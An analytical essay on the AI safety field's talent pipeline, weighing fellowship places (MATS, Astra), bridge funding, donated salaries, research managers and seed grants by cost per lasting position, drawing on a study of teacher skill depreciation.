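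A study of teachers estimated that their skills depreciate by 4.3 percent a year and that a year of teaching adds 6.8 percent. A teacher who works therefore ends the year with 2.5 percent more skill, while one who doesn't teach ends it with 4.3 percent less. Depreciation could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 8 percent a year. The estimate for more experienced teachers was 17.2 percent, but it was too imprecise to rule out no loss.

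The percentages also depend on an assumption about how a teacher's skill affects students' scores. A year's depreciation is about a fifth of a standard deviation across teachers. That would move a teacher from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, a much smaller drop than the one in the laboratory studies.

But the loss didn't disappear quickly. The gap in students' scores was slightly larger on the end-of-year exam than in the first semester, so the teachers who had waited hadn't caught up after several months back at work. One possible reason is that they had little incentive to, since neither their pay nor their next post depended on how well they taught.

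Like these teachers, many fellows are starting their careers, have spent years in education and are waiting for a first job in their chosen field. They may also do related work while they wait. Dinerstein and colleagues surveyed 200 current and former teachers and found that 54 percent had given private lessons while waiting and 39 percent had worked outside education. The 4.3 percent figure therefore comes from people who were only partly out of practice.

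Fellows have more ways to stay in practice than the Greek teachers did. A teacher who took a full-time job in the formal economy lost her place on the list, while a fellow can work full-time in machine learning and still apply for safety jobs. Fellows also have to compete for a position, which gives them a reason to keep their skills up. But the Greek curriculum didn't change during the study, so the estimate leaves out the effect of knowledge going out of date. In AI safety, that could easily be a bigger problem than forgetting. Dinerstein and colleagues warn that skills may fade faster or slower in other professions.

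### One year in two different jobs

Suppose two fellows finish MATS with the same skills and neither finds a paid position in AI safety. One becomes a machine learning engineer at an online retailer, and the other manages a restaurant. A year later, both apply to an AI safety nonprofit.

If each started with a technical skill of 100 and the Greek rates applied, the engineer would now be at 102.5 and the restaurant manager at 95.7. After three years, they would be at about 108 and 88, so even the manager would keep most of her skill. These rates come from another profession and can give only a rough idea of the gap.

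The engineer also has one more year of the experience that employers ask for. Near the end of the spring 2024 extension, most of the fellows MATS surveyed worried about whether they were ready for technical jobs. They mentioned that leading AI companies wanted three to five years of experience in software or machine learning engineering.

The two differ less in other respects. If the retailer told the engineer what to build, she had little practice in choosing research questions. Both have missed a year of AI safety research unless they kept reading, and neither has worked with their mentor since the program. A nonprofit that needs reliable code for experiments might find the engineer a better candidate than she was a year ago, but one that wants someone to choose their own research questions might prefer a recent fellow to either of them.

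The manager might still be worth hiring, because if she needed a month to catch up, she would be ready sooner than someone about to start a ten-week fellowship. The engineer may never apply, because a job that maintains her skills is also more likely to offer her a good career outside AI safety.

### Using the training elsewhere

Fellows who leave can still use their training to make AI safer, even if they never work for an AI safety organization. One alumnus told MATS that they wanted to continue working on AI policy in the US government. Another had got more people at their university interested in alignment, and their adviser was about to offer a course on AI safety.

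How useful the training is depends on how often a former fellow's job gives them a chance to apply it. A government official who helps write rules for testing AI models might use her training every week, but perhaps only once a year if she moves to the transport ministry. A government job may also be AI safety work, in which case the fellow hasn't left the field.

The same skills, such as training models and running experiments on them, can help an AI company make its models more capable. The plans that fellows gave MATS near the end of the extension included technical roles in capabilities. If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, training people in these skills could do more harm than good.

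Few alumni are known to have gone into AI capabilities work. Three told MATS in the 2024 survey that they were doing it, though others may not have answered. Clay also found alumni outside the safety teams at leading AI companies, and some of them may work on capabilities too.

If an AI company would otherwise have hired an equally good engineer, a former fellow who joins it speeds up its work very little and so does little harm. Likewise, a ministry benefits little from hiring a former fellow if it turned away someone just as good. However, people who combine technical and policy skills are scarce, so a former fellow may be harder to replace in government than at an AI company. An unusually talented researcher could be an exception, and the harm from one person who greatly speeds up capabilities work might outweigh the good that several others do in government.

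Premise 4 is therefore too strong. It is most plausible for fellows who leave for good and take jobs unrelated to AI safety. Those who return within a year or two probably still have most of their technical skill, but they may have to catch up on recent research and find someone who can vouch for their current work.

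## Whether to pay for training, bridging or jobs

Premise 5 is that an extra dollar does more when spent on salaries than on training places. Whether that is true depends on what each option costs and how often it produces a lasting position that the field wouldn't otherwise have had.

### More fellows or different fellows

More fellowship places help when employers have jobs open but can't find good enough candidates. This is rarely the case for junior research jobs, so most extra fellows would either be left waiting for a job or take one that another candidate would have got. Each fellow also needs a mentor, who might otherwise supervise an employee.

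Training for other roles looks more useful. Żurek concludes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that new programs could still do a lot of good if they trained more senior people or filled the remaining gaps in hiring. Most fellowships are for researchers. Clay (2025) argues in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* that someone who narrowly misses out on one might be outstanding at advocacy or government work but never try it, because research looks like the only way into the field.

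Clay also thought employers were too quick to prefer a manager who had been through MATS to one with a business degree and years at a technology company. A commenter with a lot of hiring experience disagreed and would choose the MATS alumnus, arguing that a researcher can learn to manage people, but the other manager can't easily learn enough to set technical priorities. A former civil servant agreed with the commenter, having taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organization until they all dropped out. If these two are right, teaching existing researchers to manage may be one of the quicker ways to get research managers.

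Training people for operations has a different problem. Clay had heard that employers are reluctant to hire inexperienced operations staff, whose mistakes can harm a whole organization. Some skills also take too long to teach. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026) says that running an organization as it grows from 100 people to 1,000 can take decades of experience. For that work, the field would have to recruit people who have already done it.

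MATS is moving toward other kinds of trainee. It added a founding and fieldbuilding track in autumn 2026 and told donors that it wanted to start a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers.

Donors could also fund fewer training places. That would leave fewer people waiting for jobs, but the field would lose some future supervisors, because programs can't reliably tell at the start who will become a supervisor and who will never find a job. Aryan Bhatt, for example, took part in Constellation's Astra Fellowship and now runs a team at Redwood Research and mentors Astra fellows.

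### Bridge funding

Bridge funding supports a trained person until a paid position comes up. It can keep good candidates from leaving just because they have run out of savings, but it doesn't create jobs or supervisors.

Some of this money already exists. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays individuals for graduate study, unpaid internships, or a few months of exploring careers and applying for jobs. Coefficient Giving aims to review applications within six weeks. A fellow who has just finished a program and needs a job could apply under the rules, but none of the nine examples of suitable applicants describes such a person. BlueDot was planning grants called *The Bridge*, but for people with a strong track record who are leaving another career.

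Coefficient Giving funded Bryce Cai for three to six months while he moved into technical AI safety. He used the grant to take an internship at SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, and it then hired him. He estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. The grant mainly saved him time, even though Coefficient Giving presumably chose its better stories to publish.

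Bridge funding that doesn't lead to a job pays for six more months of applications. It works better if the fellow also does supervised work, which provides a newer reference, or learns a skill that employers are short of. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* says that people who move from one fellowship to another are usually also applying for jobs, and that many should probably learn something the fellowships don't teach. After several rejections from research teams, a fellow might get more from six months of information security training than from a third research project.

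### Salaries, research managers and new organizations

A donated salary creates a position when an organization has a candidate and a supervisor but no money. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for the post anyway, the donor mainly saves money for a funder that already struggles to spend what it has. A donor can check whether supervision and other funding are available by asking the director which funders have turned the post down and who would supervise the new person.

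Where supervisors are scarce, funding a research manager may help more than funding a junior researcher. Research managers at MATS take on some of the mentors' work. Suppose four senior researchers each have 12 hours a week for supervision, and each junior needs four hours. They can supervise 12 juniors. If a manager takes over one of each junior's four hours, they can supervise 16.

Constellation has advertised a full-time post at $130,000 to $200,000 a year. At the middle of that range, $165,000, the manager would cost about $41,000 for each of the four extra juniors, not including the juniors' own pay. The hours are invented, and the plan fails if juniors mostly need a senior researcher's judgment about which experiments to run.

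Seed money creates new employers. A donor with $1 million could fund six or seven grants of the largest size that EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* typically makes. EA Funds expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and a few to make up for the rest. If six of seven projects failed and the seventh grew into an organization with ten staff, the donor would have helped create ten positions, though other funders would pay most of the salaries.

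A seed fund can also run out of founders to back. A footnote to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists founders as another bottleneck, but adds that grantmakers can find more by spending time searching, often outside their own networks. New organizations will also start hiring too late for many of the fellows now looking for work.

### What hiring managers proposed

In interviews in late 2025, MATS collected employers' ideas for making candidates easier to hire. Some employers wanted to observe people for longer than a three-month fellowship allows. Others wanted four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. The two ideas are compatible, because four weeks may be enough to see whether someone works well with a particular team but not whether they can run a project alone.

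At $5,000 a month, a four-week trial costs about $4,600 in stipend. The supervisor's time is worth more than the stipend. People with jobs, families or visa problems may also be unable to take part. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an applicant pointed out that even tests lasting a few days exclude people for these reasons.

Trials seem to reveal things that applications miss. The same article describes an organization where candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. It also describes a senior professional who went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. A paid trial would help if it replaced most of those stages, but not if it were added to them.

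Standard mentor evaluations would cost much less. When a fellowship ends, each mentor would rate the fellow on qualities such as research judgment, speed, communication and independence. If each form took two hours, mentors would spend 200 hours evaluating a cohort of 100. MATS already has mentors' ratings of past fellows, so it could start by asking current fellows whether it may share their ratings with employers.

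These evaluations would become useless if every mentor rated every fellow as excellent. A program could show employers how each mentor usually rates people and later check whether highly rated fellows did well in their jobs.

Some employers also wanted fellows to practice on large shared codebases, where they would submit changes for others to review. This would suit people hoping to join AI companies, but experienced engineers would have to set it up and do some of the reviewing.

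Constellation's Astra Fellowship gives employers something close to the longer observation they wanted. Fellows spend five months in Berkeley on a stipend of $8,400 a month, and Constellation expects many of them to join participating organizations. Michael Chen, for instance, worked with the research group METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Constellation says over 80 percent of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety.

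Longer programs are expensive. Five months of stipend and compute for an Astra fellow doing experimental research cost about $117,000. Longer programs also take up more of mentors' time, and an employer that can get a new fellow every few months has less reason to create a permanent job.

For governance, the hiring managers suggested placing fellows directly in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks. An agency placement has the advantage that the supervisor usually comes from outside AI safety. But citizenship and clearance rules exclude many people, and the agency may have no permanent job for the fellow afterwards. Agency placements can also be expensive. A one-time program advertised in WISP's *The AI Safety Fellowship* offered $190,000 for 12 months in a US federal agency, so $1 million would pay for five people.

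### What $1 million buys

MATS put the cost of each additional fellow in its 2026 programs at $40,800, so $1 million would fund about 24 places. The same amount would fund 200 months of bridge funding at MATS's autumn stipend of $5,000 a month, or six months each for 33 people. Or it would pay six people $165,000 each for a year, or ten people $100,000 each, the lowest salary in CBAI's advertisement for a research manager. Benefits and payroll taxes would reduce the number of people hired at either salary.

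The figure of $40,800 per fellow for MATS is probably out of date. For summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, which would leave $13,800 for everything else. In the Winter 2027 program, a technical fellow's stipend and maximum compute budget come to about $62,000. If other costs stay at $13,800, the total would be about $76,000.

These options can be compared by the number of lasting positions each adds:

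positions added = (budget ÷ cost of each place, bridge or salary) × chance that each adds a position

The chance here is the counterfactual effect after allowing for displacement, so it is much lower than a placement rate. The last column shows the chance needed for $1 million to add three positions.

| Use of the money | Cost of each | Number for $1 million | Chance needed to add three positions |
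|---|---|---|---|
| MATS place, published cost | $40,800 | 24.5 | 12% |
| MATS technical place, Winter 2027 estimate | $76,000 | 13 | 23% |
| Six-month bridge at $5,000 a month | $30,000 | 33 | 9% |
| Six-month bridge at $6,400 a month | $38,400 | 26 | 12% |
| One year's salary | $165,000 | 6 | 50% |

At the published cost, funding a salary is better value than funding a MATS place if the salary is more than four times as likely to add a position. At the Winter 2027 estimate, the threshold is about 2.2 times.

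Nobody has measured these chances, but some guesses show how the ranking can change. Suppose a MATS place raises someone's chance of a lasting position by 15 percentage points, but half of those positions would otherwise have gone to someone just as good. The net gain is then 7.5 percentage points, and $1 million spent on MATS places adds 1.8 positions. The same amount spent on salaries would add as many if 30 percent of the salaries created a lasting position. An organization with a good candidate, a free supervisor and no other funder could easily do better than 30 percent, while one without a supervisor might add nothing.

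A bridge adds a position only if the fellow would otherwise have given up, finds a job by staying, and fills a job that nobody equally good would have taken. If the chances of these are 24, 30 and 50 percent, multiplying them gives a bridge a 3.6 percent chance of adding a position, and $1 million spent on bridges adds 1.2 positions on average. The 24 percent is the earlier guess about medical trainees who lost their pay, and the 30 percent is roughly the share of job seekers with a suitable opening in the middle case.

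Bridges add many more positions per dollar when the fellow already has a job offer. Suppose the job starts in four months, when the employer's grant arrives. A bridge costs $20,000, so $1 million pays for 50 of them, and each fellow is almost certain to have a job if they wait. With the other two chances unchanged, the money adds about six positions, the same number as the six donated salaries would add if every one created a lasting job.

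Funding a salary for one year creates a lasting position only if someone keeps paying it. If the donor has to pay for three years, $1 million covers two people instead of six. Training and bridging also depend on someone else paying the fellow's eventual salary. It is reasonable to assume someone will while large funders have money they can't spend, but if funding became scarce again, the comparison would understate the cost of training.

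The options rank very differently if we count trained people instead of jobs. AI Safety Camp asked for $230,000 in stipends to support more than 150 people for three months, or about $1,500 each. It once estimated its cost per new AI safety researcher at $12,000 to $30,000, citing a preliminary result from Arb Research. At that price, $1 million would produce 33 to 83 researchers, more than any other option here, but wouldn't create jobs for them.

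Premise 5 is therefore true of only some salaries. A donor who knows an organization that has a candidate and a supervisor but no other funder should probably pay the salary. Other donors will probably do more by funding a research manager or a new organization than by funding a junior salary or another place for a junior researcher.

### Training people before the jobs exist

The best argument for more training places is that training takes time and jobs may open later. Applications for MATS's Winter 2027 program closed in September 2026. Its fellows finish in April 2027, and most of those who take an extension will need jobs between late 2027 and spring 2028. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, said in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it was preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028. If programs wait to expand until new employers start hiring, the first extra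 fellows may arrive a year or more too late.

A donor who pays for 24 places now instead of a year from now could give the field up to 24 more years of work for $1 million, if there are enough jobs when the fellows finish.

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal (2026) argues more broadly for capacity building. Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS and many other training programs, and that gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60 percent named at least one program or organization that her team was funding.

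That is good evidence that such programs can change careers, but weaker evidence about fellowships. Respondents named university groups most often, at 25 percent, while only 2 percent named MATS, which was then quite new. The survey also left out people whom the same programs had attracted but who had since given up, so it can't show how many people a program trains for each one who stays.

One argument against training people before jobs exist is that the jobs may never come. Donors may give less than expected, founders may start too few organizations, or AI may take over much of the work fellows have learned to do. In the discussion of Bergal's post, one reader who expected AI to match top researchers by about 2028 said they would already give less priority to people at the start of their careers. Another replied that people in AI safety do most of their good outside research, and that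 AI tools might let newcomers contribute without five years of experience.

It also matters that fellows can lose more than donors. If the jobs appear, the whole field benefits from having people ready. If they don't, the donor has lost some money, but the fellow may have given up a career and spent their savings while applying for work.

A program could take on part of that risk by setting aside bridge funding when it creates a place. If a quarter of fellows needed six months at $5,000 a month, this would add $7,500 to the average cost of a place. At MATS's published price, $1 million would then pay for about 21 places instead of 24. A program that isn't willing to fund fewer places in exchange for bridge funding should be cautious about encouraging people to leave secure jobs.

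### What programs should tell applicants

Someone deciding whether to leave a job for a fellowship needs to know how many earlier fellows looked for a salaried position, how many found one, and how long it took. MATS's published rates don't separate open-ended jobs from six-month grants. Constellation's figure for Astra is clearer because it covers full-time roles, but the program page doesn't give the cohort's size or say how many of the roles were temporary.

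A program should report what everyone who finished it is doing one year and two years later. It should count salaried positions, grants, doctorates and further fellowships separately, and list how many people were still looking, had left the field or couldn't be traced. People who had a job in AI safety before the program should be a separate group. Small programs may need to combine several cohorts so that nobody can identify individual fellows.

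Applicants should also know that past results come from years when fewer people were finishing fellowships. A new program with no results yet should tell applicants so, and not quote the placement rate of a more selective program.

This would cost little compared with the training, since programs already keep in touch with many of their alumni. But programs that publish honest figures might lose applicants to those that publish flattering ones. Coefficient Giving could prevent this by requiring every fellowship it funds to report the same statistics.
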